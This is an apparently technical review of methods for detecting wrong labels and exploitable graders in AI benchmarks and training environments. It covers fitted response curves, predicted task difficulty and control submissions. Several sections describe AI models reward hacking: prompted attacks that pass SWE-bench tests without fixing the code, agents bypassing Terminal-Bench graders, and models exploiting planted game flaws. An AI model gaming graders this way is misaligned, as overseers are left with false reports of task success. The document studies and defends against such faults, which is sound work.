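Developers need estimates of the models' ability to find flawed questions, but flawed questions distort those estimates. Land and Bikel therefore estimate ability from the more trustworthy questions first. They drop 137 questions on which the most common answer was tied or invalid, and 1,685 on which every generative model gave the same answer. For each of the remaining 19,164, they correlate the models' results on that question with the models' average accuracy on the rest of its subset. They then use the 16,300 questions with a correlation above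 0.2 in a first fit, which estimates each model's ability θ on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. To keep the fit stable, they use the same discrimination for all questions in a subset, and set each curve's floor to the chance of a lucky guess and its ceiling to 1.

The method therefore begins with a correlation test, and such tests need most of the tasks to be sound. On these benchmarks, where most labels are right, removing the filter lowers precision in the top 200 only from 95% to 92%.

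### Two forced fits

With the abilities frozen, Land and Bikel fit every question twice. In one fit they force the ceiling to 1, so the curve can only rise. In the other they force it to 0, so the curve can only fall. The floor c is free in both fits, and in the falling one it is the pass rate of the weakest models. The indicator is

Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

where ℓ is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to the observed passes and failures, averaged over the models. A positive value means that the falling curve fits better.

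For example, suppose five weak models have an ability of −1 and five strong ones an ability of +1. One weak model and three strong ones pass a task. A rising curve can match both pass rates, 20% and 60%, which gives an average log-likelihood of −0.587. The closest falling curve is a flat line at the overall pass rate of 40%, which gives −0.673. The indicator is −0.673 − (−0.587) = −0.086, so the task looks sound. If three weak models and one strong model pass instead, the indicator is +0.086.

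The indicator therefore detects inversions but not faults that only flatten a profile. The strict and lenient graders from the earlier table both get a negative value because their profiles still rise.

### Why the ceiling alone ranks questions poorly

Land and Bikel tried a simpler method, fitting one curve per question with a free ceiling and reviewing the questions with the lowest ceilings, but found two problems. First, the estimates cluster at the ends of the scale, with 151 questions below 0.001 and 12,357 above 0.999, so they give almost no order within either group. Second, the fitting program can return a curve that is better than its near neighbors but not the best overall. One RewardBench 2 question had a clearly inverted profile, yet the free fit gave it a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious. Starting the program from a falling curve produced a better fit, with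 a ceiling of 0.

A small panel makes the ceiling even harder to interpret, because a question too hard for nearly all of the models looks much like a question with no right answer. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted the four-parameter form to 41,871 questions with only 12 models, using a neural network to estimate the parameters. They read a low ceiling as a sign of flawed question design, but the three benchmarks with the lowest average ceilings, TheoremQA, GPQA Diamond and Chinese SimpleQA, also had the highest average difficulty.

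### What the detector found

The table compares several ways of ranking the same questions. Average precision summarizes a whole ranking by taking the mean of the precision at each faulty question's position.

| Ranking method | Precision in top 100 | Precision in top 200 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling indicator | 98.0% | 95.0% | 0.843 |
| Disagreement with the label among the ten strongest models | 89.0% | 91.5% | 0.761 |
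| Classifier trained on the four fitted parameters | 93.0% | 90.0% | 0.717 |
| Low correlation with the rest of the subset | 98.0% | 88.0% | 0.694 |
| Low free ceiling | 95.0% | 87.0% | 0.703 |
| Disagreement among all models | 80.0% | 73.5% | 0.533 |
| Low discrimination in a plain two-parameter fit | 95.0% | 72.5% | 0.642 |

The two-parameter fit does well at the very top and then drops sharply. It has no ceiling parameter, so difficulty and discrimination have to account for every odd profile.

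The 95% figure excludes questions with subjective labels. The indicator flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those ranked. If subjective questions count as faulty, its precision on those 874 was 81%, compared with 78.6% for the same number of questions ranked by the ten-model count. Among the questions it did not flag, 3% were mislabeled or subjective.

### What the small gain means for a small panel

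In the top 200, the forced-ceiling indicator found 190 wrong labels and the ten-model count found 183. The count needs no curve fitting. A developer only has to know which ten models are strongest and see how often they fail. Land and Bikel also reran the comparison on smaller panels, which they thinned evenly so that each still ran from weak to strong. These are the precisions in the top 100:

| Models in the panel | Forced-ceiling indicator | Ten-model count | Difference in points |
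|---|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98.0% | 89.0% | +9.0 |
| 57 | 97.0% | 88.0% | +9.0 |
| 29 | 90.0% | 86.2% | +3.8 |
| 15 | 85.2% | 84.7% | +0.5 |
| 7 | 71.0% | 75.0% | −4.0 |

With seven models, the count includes all of them and beats the fitted curves. This evidence gives a developer with fifteen or fewer models little reason to fit curves. Hardy and colleagues also warn that methods based on a fitted statistical model can become unstable with 50 models and 200 questions.

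The worked example shows why the number of models matters. An indicator of +0.086 from ten models means the results are about 2.4 times as probable under the falling curve as under the rising one. The same value from 114 independent models would mean they are almost 19,000 times as probable. Real models share training data and techniques, so 114 of them provide less evidence than that.

Even the figures for small panels come from a very large pool of questions, in which the top 200 were about 1% of those ranked. In a batch of 500 environments, the top 1% is only five tasks, and precision is lower further down the list.

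There is still a good reason to fit a curve: the ten-model count leaves out the weak models, so it can't distinguish a hard task from a faulty one. Suppose the strongest models pass a difficult programming task 10% of the time and the weaker ones never do. The count would rank it among the most suspicious tasks, but the forced-ceiling indicator would be negative because the pass rate rises with model strength. Multiple-choice benchmarks contain few tasks like this, since guessing alone passes a quarter or half of the time. The comparison may therefore understate what a curve adds when tasks are hard by design, as training tasks often are.

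### How far to trust the labels

Checking 20,000 questions by hand was impractical, so the precision figures depend on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to judge the labels. For each question, it read up to three arguments from strong models whose answer matched the benchmark's label and up to three from models that chose the leading alternative. It then classified the label as correct, wrong, subjective or uncertain.

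This evaluation is somewhat circular. The indicator rises when strong models disagree with a label, and a strong model then decides whether they were right. If strong models make the same mistake, the evaluation may count it as a success for the detector. Land and Bikel removed GPT-5.4, the adjudicator, from the panel and got almost the same ranking, with the same 98% precision in the top 100. The adjudicator's own answers therefore did not drive the result, but the other strong models may share its biases. Land and Bikel also reviewed by hand the questions with an indicator above 0.05, except those from GPQA Diamond. They found that the adjudicator had caught many real faults but sometimes accepted a label that they considered subjective.

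Only specialists can judge the answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, so Land and Bikel treated it differently and assumed that all of its labels were correct. The indicator was positive for 6 of its 165 questions, one of them in the top 200. On these questions, the weaker models seemed to guess almost at random, while the stronger ones converged on the same plausible wrong option. A wrong answer key would produce the same pattern, so the responses alone are not enough to tell whether the models or the key is wrong.

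### Wrong labels and faulty graders

According to Land and Bikel's counts for each subset, 703 of the 874 flagged questions required the model to choose between two responses. Inversion tests suit this kind of question best because a wrong label reverses the grader completely, which faulty tests for a programming task rarely do.

RM-Bench supplied 596 of the 874. It tests whether models prefer substance to style, and its hardest pairs contain a short correct response and a longer, better formatted one with an error. RM-Bench often shortens the correct response until it is useless. It also includes several stylistic variants of each pair, so one original mistake can appear in the ranking many times. The top 200 therefore probably contain fewer than 190 separate mistakes.

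The multiple-choice version of GSM8K produced only 5 flags among 1,296 questions. One flagged question asks how many apples two people eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The key gives 150, and the correct answer, 240, is not among the options. Truong and colleagues found far more faults in the original GSM8K, but most were in the program that read the models' answers. Multiple choice largely removes that kind of fault, so the 95% figure is about wrong labels and provides little evidence about faulty grading programs.

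Some flagged pairs came from test suites that accepted incorrect programs. In one, a JavaScript function has to return two counts but returns only the second, because the programmer wrote parentheses where the language requires square brackets. The benchmark labeled this program correct because it had passed the unit tests. Strong models revealed the error when they compared the two finished programs and chose the other one. If they had written the function themselves, they would probably have written it correctly and passed, and the gap in the tests would have gone unnoticed. A developer who wants to find false accepts might learn more by asking strong models to judge accepted work than by looking at those models' pass rates.

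### One ability for every task

Like the correlation tests, the forced-ceiling indicator assumes that one number describes how strong a model is on every kind of question. This assumption worked fairly well for Land and Bikel. When they hid a random 10% of the responses, the fitted curves predicted the hidden responses better than each question's overall pass rate did. But reward models did better on preference benchmarks than their overall ability suggested, and worse on mathematics, typically by 0.2 to 0.5 of a standard deviation.

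A single question can also draw on several abilities. *BenchMIRT* (Ai2, 2026), a method for auditing benchmarks one prompt at a time, gives the example of a social-bias question about a grandfather and grandson trying to book an Uber. To answer well, a model has to avoid assumptions about age and keep track of which person is which. If the models that rank highest overall are weaker at one of these abilities, a sound task that depends on it may look inverted.

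### A reward model that agreed with wrong labels

A capable model should usually disagree with a wrong label. But on the preference benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 built on Meta's Llama agreed with 78% of the labels that the indicator had flagged, while the other reward models agreed with 38%. Reward models showed no such tendency on the factual multiple-choice questions.

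Land and Bikel leave two explanations open. Because the model was trained on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, its training data may have accidentally included benchmark questions with their labels. Or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks, for example by training it on synthetic data modeled on them or by choosing whichever version scored best. The response matrix is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and the training data is not public.

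*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that, to guard against contamination, the developers removed every training pair that shared a run of 13 words with a benchmark prompt. They later searched for shorter matches in the responses as well and found no real contamination. The team had already found benchmark prompts in the previous generation's data and had to release a cleaned version, as *Skywork-Reward* (2024) describes. Word matching can find copied text, but it would miss paraphrases and pairs built by the same recipe as the benchmark.

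Another result suggests that contamination is not the full explanation. Liu and colleagues trained a model of the same size on the same 26 million pairs, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3 instead of Llama. It scored 70.1% on the hardest part of RM-Bench, against 86.5% for the Llama version. Contamination would explain this difference only if the Llama version had memorized much more of that data.

For someone choosing reference models, how a model learned a faulty grader's verdicts matters less than the effect. Such a model passes tasks that equally strong models fail. If it ranks near the top of the panel, it raises the strong end of the profile and can hide an inversion. Memorized answers can also create inversions on sound tasks. Land and Bikel suggest treating unusual agreement with flagged labels as a reason to investigate a model, but not as proof of contamination.

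### Unanimous results

The ranking excluded the 1,685 questions on which all the generative models agreed with one another. On 27 of these, they all disagreed with the label. Land and Bikel read all 27 and judged 22 of the labels wrong and the other 5 subjective. In one, the task is to write a sorting algorithm in the Lean programming language and explain the code. The response labeled better has a one-sentence description of the algorithm and no code, while the rejected response attempts an implementation.

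On a multiple-choice benchmark, it makes sense to review unanimous failures first, because more than a hundred models are very unlikely to all miss a two-option question by chance. But a model that cannot do an open-ended task fails it, so a unanimous failure there may only mean that the task is too hard for the panel.

Every model passed the other 1,658 questions, and the researchers did not examine them. Skipping them is reasonable for preference pairs, where a label that every model agrees with is probably right. But in a training environment, a unanimous pass may come from an easy task or from a grader that accepts anything. Including these tasks in the fit would not help, since a column of passes contains no sign of an inversion. To suspect such a grader, a developer needs a reason from outside the response matrix to think the task should have been hard.

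## The case for comparing pass rates with an outside measure of difficulty

To judge how hard a task should be, programmers can estimate how long it would take, or a statistical model can predict its difficulty from its description and reference solution. If a panel passes far more often than the estimate implies, the grader is worth reviewing, even if the profile rises in the normal way.

### How a loophole disappears into the fitted difficulty

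Suppose three reference models have abilities of −1, 0 and 1, and a task has a true difficulty of 3. Under the Rasch model they should pass about 2%, 5% and 12% of the time. But the grader has a loophole that stronger models find more easily, and the loophole raises the pass rates to 27%, 50% and 73%. A sound task with a difficulty of 0 would have the same rates, so the fitting program gives this task a difficulty of 0, and the expected and observed pass rates match.

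No statistic computed from the response matrix can reveal this loophole, because a sound but easier task would produce the same matrix. The grader in the example accepts 26%, 48% and 69% of the three models' failed attempts. This pattern is plausible because judge models without an answer key also tend to accept more wrong answers from stronger models.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) describes fitted difficulty as a summary of how hard a task appeared. The paper notes that fitted difficulty can be affected by how strict the grader is and how familiar the models are with the task.

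Raw pass rates are a poor guide to whether a grader is flawed. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines tasks rejected by the maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. Tasks with hackable graders had an average pass rate of 41%, compared with 64% for tasks that were too easy. A pass rate of 41% is well within the range that developers want for training, so it would make them suspicious only if they expected the task to be much harder.

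Faults that make a task too hard can be just as difficult to detect. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a system that builds coding benchmarks automatically and checks whether they rank models in a known order. Engineers rated 6 of 30 sampled tasks as poor, mostly because the description was unclear or incomplete. The paper acknowledges that its check misses such faults when they lower every model's pass rate alike.

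### An audit of 49 programming tasks

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) tested whether models pass tasks with loose tests more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. For the paper's first version, in June 2026, Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches (changes to the code) that would pass the tests for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks without solving the problems. For each task, the model saw the problem description, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution, which the prompt labeled as the fix to avoid. It then proposed up to three patches. Of the 127 patches, 25 passed the tests, across 14 of the 49 tasks.

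Rajan then collected the public results of 134 submissions to the benchmark's leaderboard, each of which combines a model with the software that lets it act. For an outside measure of difficulty, Rajan used the SWE-bench Verified annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take. For each submission, Rajan compared pass rates on flagged and unflagged tasks within each difficulty band and pooled the differences. Submissions passed the 14 flagged tasks 14.14 percentage points more often than other tasks in the same band. Without the bands, the gap was 25.64 points, so almost half of it arose because the flagged tasks were easier by the annotators' estimates.

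The gap was positive for 123 of the 134 submissions, including both weak and strong models. This fits a shift of the whole profile rather than an inversion. If the loose tests caused the shift, the audit would be good evidence for using an outside measure of difficulty.

### Why 134 submissions add less than they seem to

All 134 submissions attempted the same tasks, only 14 of which were flagged. If a few flagged tasks are easy for reasons the annotators overlooked, nearly every submission does well on them. A confidence interval that treats each submission as separate evidence is therefore too narrow. The sample was also not random, because Rajan took the first 50 tasks in the dataset's order and dropped one whose reference solution failed in the test setup. All of them come from two of the benchmark's 12 projects, the astronomy library astropy and the web framework Django.

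In a revised version dated November 2026, Rajan addressed the first problem by resampling tasks instead of submissions. Rajan drew 2,000 random sets of 14 tasks, each with the same mix of difficulty bands as the flagged set, and calculated the gap for each. About 8% of the random sets had a gap at least as large as the original.

The revision also withdrew three of the 14 flags. Rajan compared every passing patch with the reference solution, ran both on the same inputs, and found that the supposed exploits on three Django tasks were the correct fix, either exactly or with a trivial change. That left 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%) with a loophole, and the gap fell to 7.6 points. The three Django tasks, which showed no evidence of loose tests, had accounted for nearly half of the original gap. They may have had high pass rates because their fixes were so short that a model wrote the correct one even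 when asked for a wrong answer.

Rajan repeated the attack with a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found many more loopholes. The table shows the main results. Its last column gives a stricter comparison, in which the random sets also match the flagged set on how many tasks Sonnet 5.5 could pass with any patch, right or wrong.

| Flagged tasks | Number | Gap in points | Random sets that match the gap | Random sets that match it in the stricter comparison |
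|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4, original flags | 14 | 14.1 | 8% | not reported |
| Sonnet 4, without the correct fixes | 11 | 7.6 | 25% | 50% |
| Sonnet 5.5, one run | 28 | 28.6 | under 0.1% | 9% |
| Sonnet 5.5, loophole found in at least two of three runs | 29 | 30.9 | 0.3% | 1.4% |
| Every task that Sonnet 5.5 passed in one run | 32 | 27.1 | 0.1% | not applicable |

Most of the 28.6-point gap reflects how easy the tasks are to pass, since tasks that the attacker could pass by any means show almost the same gap (last row). The results pooled over three runs still suggest that loopholes add to the gap, an effect Rajan calls real but modest.

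Even a reliable gap would not show that the extra passes are wrong. A test suite with few checks accepts more incorrect patches, but also more correct patches that solve the problem in an unusual way. So models may pass such tasks more often while solving them legitimately.

### Strict tests among the comparison tasks

A gap can also arise because the unflagged tasks are too hard to pass. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) looked for tests that demand details the description never mentions. Two language models read the description and tests for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and both judged the tests too strict on 117 of them. The table gives the average share of the top 30 submissions that solved each kind of task, broken down by the same human difficulty ratings.

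| Estimated time to fix | Tasks | Share with strict tests | Solved, strict tests | Solved, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 13% | 41% | 93% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 25% | 32% | 85% |
| Over 1 hour | 45 | 58% | 16% | 68% |

Within every band, tasks with strict tests have a pass rate more than 50 points lower. This difference is much larger than the gap in Rajan's audit and may explain part of it. The judges found strict tests on 27% of the astropy tasks and 20% of the Django tasks. At those rates, Rajan's sample would include about 11 tasks with strict tests. If all 11 were among the 35 tasks that Rajan originally left unflagged, they would lower that group's average pass rate by about 16 points. That could produce the original 14-point gap even with no false accepts. This is an extreme case, since some of the 11 were probably among the flagged tasks,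 but it shows that a comparison group needs checking too.

Aggarwal and Hu also tested whether the graders caused the low pass rates. They had a language model loosen the test requirements that the task descriptions left open, then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change. Of these, 61% passed. When the researchers forced the same kind of loosening on tasks that neither judge had flagged, 29% passed. Only the tests changed, so the difficulty of the tasks cannot explain the new passes. Some of those patches may still be wrong, so 61% is an upper limit on the share that the strict tests had wrongly rejected. A developer who suspects false accepts could instead tighten the tests and regrade the attempts that passed.

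### A loophole matters only if the panel uses it

An attack shows what a grader would accept, but reference models may never submit anything similar. Rajan found loopholes in 9 of 112 tasks from DeepSWE, another programming benchmark. But the checks confirmed as wrong only 12 (0.9%) of the 1,344 passing patches from five of the leading models on that benchmark. Rajan treats this as a lower bound, because a patch had to fail several reviews to count. If the true figure is close to 0.9%, the loopholes hardly changed the pass rates, so even a perfect estimate of difficulty would not have revealed them.

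Models seem to exploit loopholes more often when they cannot easily do the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) planted flaws in three games, including Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, and made each game harder in five steps. Most of the five models exploited the flaws more often as difficulty rose. Excess passes should therefore be most common on hard tasks, where they are also easiest to detect because an outside measure of difficulty predicts few passes.

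### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

Human ratings are expensive, and three broad bands leave much of the variation between tasks unexplained. Ge and colleagues instead predict the difficulty of each task without running any model on it. Their method has four steps:

1. Fit the Rasch model to tasks that many agents have already attempted, which gives each task a difficulty b.
2. Turn each task into a list of numbers. Some are scores that a language model gives for questions such as how complex the fix is and how easy it is to check. Others are an embedding, the internal representation that a language model forms when it reads the task and its solution.
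3. Use ridge regression, a form of linear regression that keeps the weights small, to find the weights that best predict b from these numbers.
4. Apply the weights to a new task, and put the predicted difficulty into the Rasch formula with the known ability of each agent.

They measured accuracy by AUC, which here is the chance that a successful attempt had a higher predicted probability of passing than a failed one. The table gives the results for the rubric scores alone. Adding embeddings improved AUC by at most 0.02 on new tasks. GSO is a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster.

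| Tasks to predict | Average pass rates only | Predicted difficulty | Difficulty fitted to the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks, SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.840 | 0.945 |
| New tasks, SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.743 | 0.918 |
| New tasks, GSO | 0.718 | 0.778 | 0.916 |
| New tasks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.794 | 0.932 |
| Unseen benchmark, SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| Unseen benchmark, GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

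Much of an AUC of 0.84 can come from differences between agents rather than between tasks. Strong agents succeed more often than weak ones, so a method that uses only the agent's identity already does fairly well. Krsteski and Meyer gave every task in 17 benchmarks the same difficulty and still got an AUC of 0.715. They argue for using the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty, which is 1 when the predictions order the tasks perfectly and 0 when the predicted order is unrelated to the fitted one.

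Predictions are only modestly accurate by that measure. *Messier* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.26 within benchmarks, using only the text of 9,299 tasks. Krsteski and Meyer reached 0.40 with more features, including the uncertainty in several small language models' predictions of each next word in a written attempt to reason through the task. That correlation fell to 0.23 on benchmarks that were not in the predictor's training data.

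Lee, Jung and Nam (2026), in *DARE*, did better on a narrower problem. They predicted the share of agents that would fail each of 2,594 Python repair tasks, using 151 features of the description, code, reference solution and tests. Rank correlations were between 0.48 and 0.62 on sets of tasks held out from training. The average error was between 12 and 25 percentage points, and was largest on SWE-bench Verified. A lenient grader that raised the pass rate by 20 points would therefore be hard to distinguish from ordinary prediction error.

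Their study also supports the approach's assumption that one difficulty scale can serve an entire panel. When the researchers split 125 agents into a stronger and a weaker half, the order of task difficulty was nearly the same for both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

### Keeping the prediction independent of the grader

A predictor that uses the tests as input may not give an outside measure of difficulty. It may learn that tasks with few checks have high pass rates, and would then predict a high pass rate for a task with a loose grader. A task with a loophole would again look like an easy one. In Lee and colleagues' predictor, features of the tests accounted for about 20% of the weight.

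Leaving the tests out lowered AUC only slightly in Ge and colleagues' experiments, from 0.845 to 0.837 on SWE-bench Verified and by no more than 0.015 on the other three benchmarks. A developer who wants to audit graders should probably accept that loss.

Faulty graders can also distort the predictor through its training data, because the fitted difficulties it learns from already include their effects. If spreadsheet tasks in the training set usually had lenient graders, the predictor would learn that spreadsheet tasks are easy, and a new spreadsheet task with a lenient grader would look normal. The training tasks therefore need sound graders, or difficulty ratings from people.

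### How surprising a pass rate has to be

A residual is the difference between the observed and predicted results. Suppose a reference model has an ability of 1 and a task has a predicted difficulty of 3. The Rasch formula gives an expected pass rate of σ(1 − 3), or about 12%. Six passes in eight attempts would look extraordinary, because the probability of six or more passes at that rate is about 0.006%.

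That calculation assumes the prediction is exactly right. If the prediction was off by 2 and the true difficulty is 1, the expected pass rate is 50%. The probability of six or more passes in eight attempts is then 14%, so that result would not be suspicious.

Errors of this size are common. Krsteski and Meyer's figures for two tasks imply that the standard deviation of difficulty within SWE-bench Verified is about 2.5 units. If predicted and actual difficulty have a correlation of 0.4, the typical error is √(1 − 0.4²) × 2.5, or about 2.3 units. If the errors are normally distributed, the prediction would be at least 2 units too high for about one task in five. Averaged over all errors, the probability of six or more passes on a sound task with a predicted difficulty of 3 is about 12%, compared with 0.006% if the prediction were exact. With a typical error of half a unit, it would be about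 0.07%.

Running the model eighty times instead of eight would measure its pass rate much more precisely, but the predicted difficulty would be just as uncertain. Adding a second reference model also helps little, because both models are compared with the same prediction.

The choice of reference model matters because excess passes are easier to see in models that are expected to fail. A model with an ability of 5 should pass the same task 88% of the time, so it has a 36% chance of passing all eight attempts even if the grader is sound. If a grader accepts anything, a developer can detect the flaw without a model by submitting an empty solution.

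Residuals may be more useful for judging a batch of tasks than a single one. If prediction errors are independent, the average error over 100 tasks is about 0.23 units, so a supplier whose tasks are all one unit easier than predicted would stand out. But that assumption is doubtful when the tasks differ in kind from those the predictor was trained on. Lee and colleagues had to run two agents on each new set of tasks to adjust the overall level of their predictions. If a lenient grader raised those agents' pass rates, the adjustment would hide the shift the developer was looking for.

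### Residuals as a test for bad graders

Krsteski and Meyer come closest to using residuals in this way. They subtract predicted difficulty from observed difficulty, both in standard deviations, so a positive residual means a task was harder than expected. They then examine two tasks from OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified.

In the first, django-14725, the description leaves out information that the tests require. Agents passed it 9% of the time, and the residual was +1.41. OpenAI discussed the second, django-11451, as an example of contamination. Agents passed it 72% of the time, and the residual was −0.56. Both residuals have the expected sign.

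Two examples are too few to show that the method works. The predictor also contributed almost nothing to these two, because it estimated the same difficulty for both tasks, 0.05 standard deviations above average. The residuals differ only because the observed pass rates do, so ranking the tasks by pass rate would have given the same result.

The second task also shows how hard it is to interpret an unexpectedly high pass rate. It is one of the three tasks in which Rajan first reported a loophole but later found that the passing patches were correct. A negative residual might come from a loophole, a memorized solution or a fix that is simpler than the description suggests, and only the loophole is a fault in the grader.

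Other work on predicted difficulty has different aims. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026), for example, proposes difficulty scores for checking whether a benchmark contains a balanced mix of easy and hard tasks. No published study appears to have ranked tasks by their residuals and then had reviewers examine the graders, so there is no precision figure to compare with those for correlation tests and fitted curves.

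## The case for checking graders directly

A developer can test whether a grader accepts wrong work by giving it work known to be wrong. Several research groups trust this kind of test more than any inference from pass rates, because the same pass rate can have many causes. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that leaderboard scores cannot show whether a grader is reliable. They had built a system that writes graders automatically, and they needed trustworthy official graders to compare it with. They did not think reading a grader's code was enough either, so they ran each grader on attempts they already knew to be right or wrong.

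### Five explanations for a pass rate of zero

The most detailed evidence that pass rates are ambiguous comes from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* examines the records from building its third version. They cover 1,081 pull requests (proposed additions or changes), 639 scored tasks and 28,801 trials, at a total cost of $105,933. Of the trials, 21,219 were ordinary attempts by AI agents. In another 4,668, the agent was told to pass by any available route. The rest were controls: 1,605 runs of a reference solution and 1,309 submissions of an empty one.

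On 125 tasks, no ordinary attempt passed. The researchers ran checks on these tasks in a fixed order and gave each task the first label that fit.

| Check, in order | Label | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reference solution fail? | Broken reference solution | 14 |
| Did infrastructure cause at least half of the ordinary failures? | Infrastructure failure | 8 |
| Is there firm evidence of a way around the grader? | Passable only by bypassing the grader | 4 |
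| Is there at least one run of the reference solution, and did every run pass? | Certified unsolved | 78 |
| None of the above | Uncertified | 21 |

In the third check, the researchers counted a bypass only if they could recover a file or other artifact that defeated the grader at the moment of grading. They did not count a suspicious score alone or a change that the agent later undid.

A developer who assumed that all 125 tasks were hard would lack good evidence for 47 of them (38%). Two tasks show how different the causes of a 0% pass rate can be. On iron-codex, agents failed 33 times, typically after writing about 275,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the reference solution passed. On pipeline-tied-weights, the infrastructure failed in all 18 ordinary attempts before the agent had done any substantial work.

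*Good Benchmarks* (2026), which draws on experience building Terminal-Bench tasks, mentions that fixing a bug in a task sometimes turned it from very hard to very easy. This suggests that the bug had been the main difficulty.

The label "certified unsolved" gives less assurance than it suggests, because for 53 of the 78 tasks it rests on a single run of the reference solution. A grader that accepted the same correct solution only 70% of the time would have a 70% chance of passing a one-run check and a 49% chance of passing a two-run check. Requiring two recorded runs cuts the 78 tasks to 25. None of the checks covers graders that accept the reference solution but reject other valid ones, so some of the 78 tasks may have tests that are too strict. The labeling of individual trials was also imperfect. The majority verdict of a panel of judge models matched the researchers' own labels on 41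 of 53 contested trials.

### Why a loophole raises no alarm

The same records include 555 pull requests that closed without entering the benchmark, 349 of which had reached trials. The table gives the average pass rate in ordinary attempts for each of the main reasons for rejection. An overfitted grader accepts only a particular solution.

| Main reason for rejection | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
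| Too easy | 0.64 |
| Poor quality or metadata | 0.45 |
| Hackable grader | 0.41 |
| Broken or nondeterministic | 0.18 |
| Ambiguous or underspecified | 0.17 |
| Overfitted grader, or too hard | 0.10 |

The three lowest figures are close together, so a developer cannot tell from a low pass rate whether the description, the grader or the setup is at fault.

Hackable graders are even harder to notice because their average pass rate is unremarkable. Suppose a weak model really completes a task in 2% of attempts and a strong one in 18%, and the grader also passes 34% of each model's failed attempts. The observed pass rates are 35% and 46%, with an average of about 41%. The stronger model still has the higher pass rate, so there is no inversion, and the average is what you would expect from a sound task of medium difficulty.

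A loophole may also have no effect on the pass rate. Four of the 125 tasks had graders that an agent could bypass, yet their pass rate in ordinary attempts was zero because none of those attempts succeeded in bypassing the grader.

The broad pattern in these averages is more reliable than the exact figure of 0.41. A judge model read each review thread once and chose a single main reason, although a task can have several faults. Random mistakes in those labels would make the differences between causes look smaller than they are. The averages also don't show the spread within each group.

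### Attempts with a known verdict

A control is an attempt for which the developer knows the right verdict in advance. Three kinds are in common use:

- The reference solution should pass. If it fails, the grader, the solution or the setup is broken.
- An empty submission should fail. If it passes, the grader rewards doing nothing.
- A near-miss should fail. It is a copy of the reference solution with one necessary step missing or one value slightly wrong, and it tests whether the grader checks that step or value.

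Zhang and colleagues add a fourth kind, which they call an equivalent. It differs from the reference solution in some harmless way, such as an extra look-up that changes nothing, and it should pass.

One of their examples, from τ²-bench, shows why testing a grader with an empty submission is not enough. In τ²-bench, an agent handles requests from simulated customers. Here, a bank customer asks whether her spending qualifies her for a rebate on her card's annual fee. In a correct run, the agent verifies her identity and records that it did so, checks her transactions, and leaves an application for a new card in the database. The near-miss omits only the step that records the verification, and the official grader rejects it. A grader that a coding agent had written for the same task rejected an empty run but accepted the near-miss, because the conversation still contained the customer's date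 of birth.

Unlike pass rates, controls require no assumptions about the models. An unusually high pass rate is suspicious only if the developer can trust the predicted difficulty. A grader that accepts an empty submission for a task that requires work is faulty, regardless of how strong the reference models are or how few attempts they made. Grading the reference solution or an empty submission also requires no model, so a developer can run both controls on every task.

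Near-misses take more care, because a small change does not always make a solution wrong. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, Zhang and colleagues cut reference scripts short and altered output files by fixed rules, such as multiplying a number by 1.1. The official tests accepted 44 of the 133 altered attempts. A manual review found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, and only 10 were grader errors. Counting all 44 as false accepts would have overstated the number more than fourfold.

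Controls can also miss part of a grader. Mutation testing can find such gaps: the developer deletes or changes one check in the grader and runs the controls again. If no verdict changes, the controls don't test that check. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) used 1,410 such alterations to test their controls for 222 tasks. They also repeated each run from the same starting point, because a grader that changes its verdict on the same attempt is faulty whichever verdict is right.

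### Faults confirmed in official graders

Zhang and colleagues applied controls to six benchmarks and counted a fault only if the official grader gave the wrong verdict on an attempt they had run. The first column of numbers shows how many tasks they could test.

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Confirmed faults |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, airline and banking | 146 | 23 give full marks to an empty run, and 33 others accept at least one near-miss |
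| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 accept the reference solution with one block of changes missing |
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 accept a wrong attempt or reject a correct one |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 change their verdict on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 33 | 6 accept a defective result |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 39 | 3 accept a defective result |

On the 23 τ²-bench tasks, the right outcome is an unchanged database, and the grader checks nothing else. This weakness was already known from τ-bench, the benchmark's predecessor. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes a task in which a customer wants a refund and the agent should look up the ticket and refuse if it is non-refundable. An agent that does nothing also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. Such an agent scored 38% on the airline tasks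 and 6% on the retail ones. This fault might even produce an inversion, because a weak model that gives up early could do well on tasks like these while a stronger one sometimes acts and makes a mistake.

The 33 other faulty τ²-bench tasks would pass a check that used only empty submissions. On average, their graders caught 53% of the near-misses, so an agent that skipped a required step or got a value slightly wrong would have about an even chance of passing.

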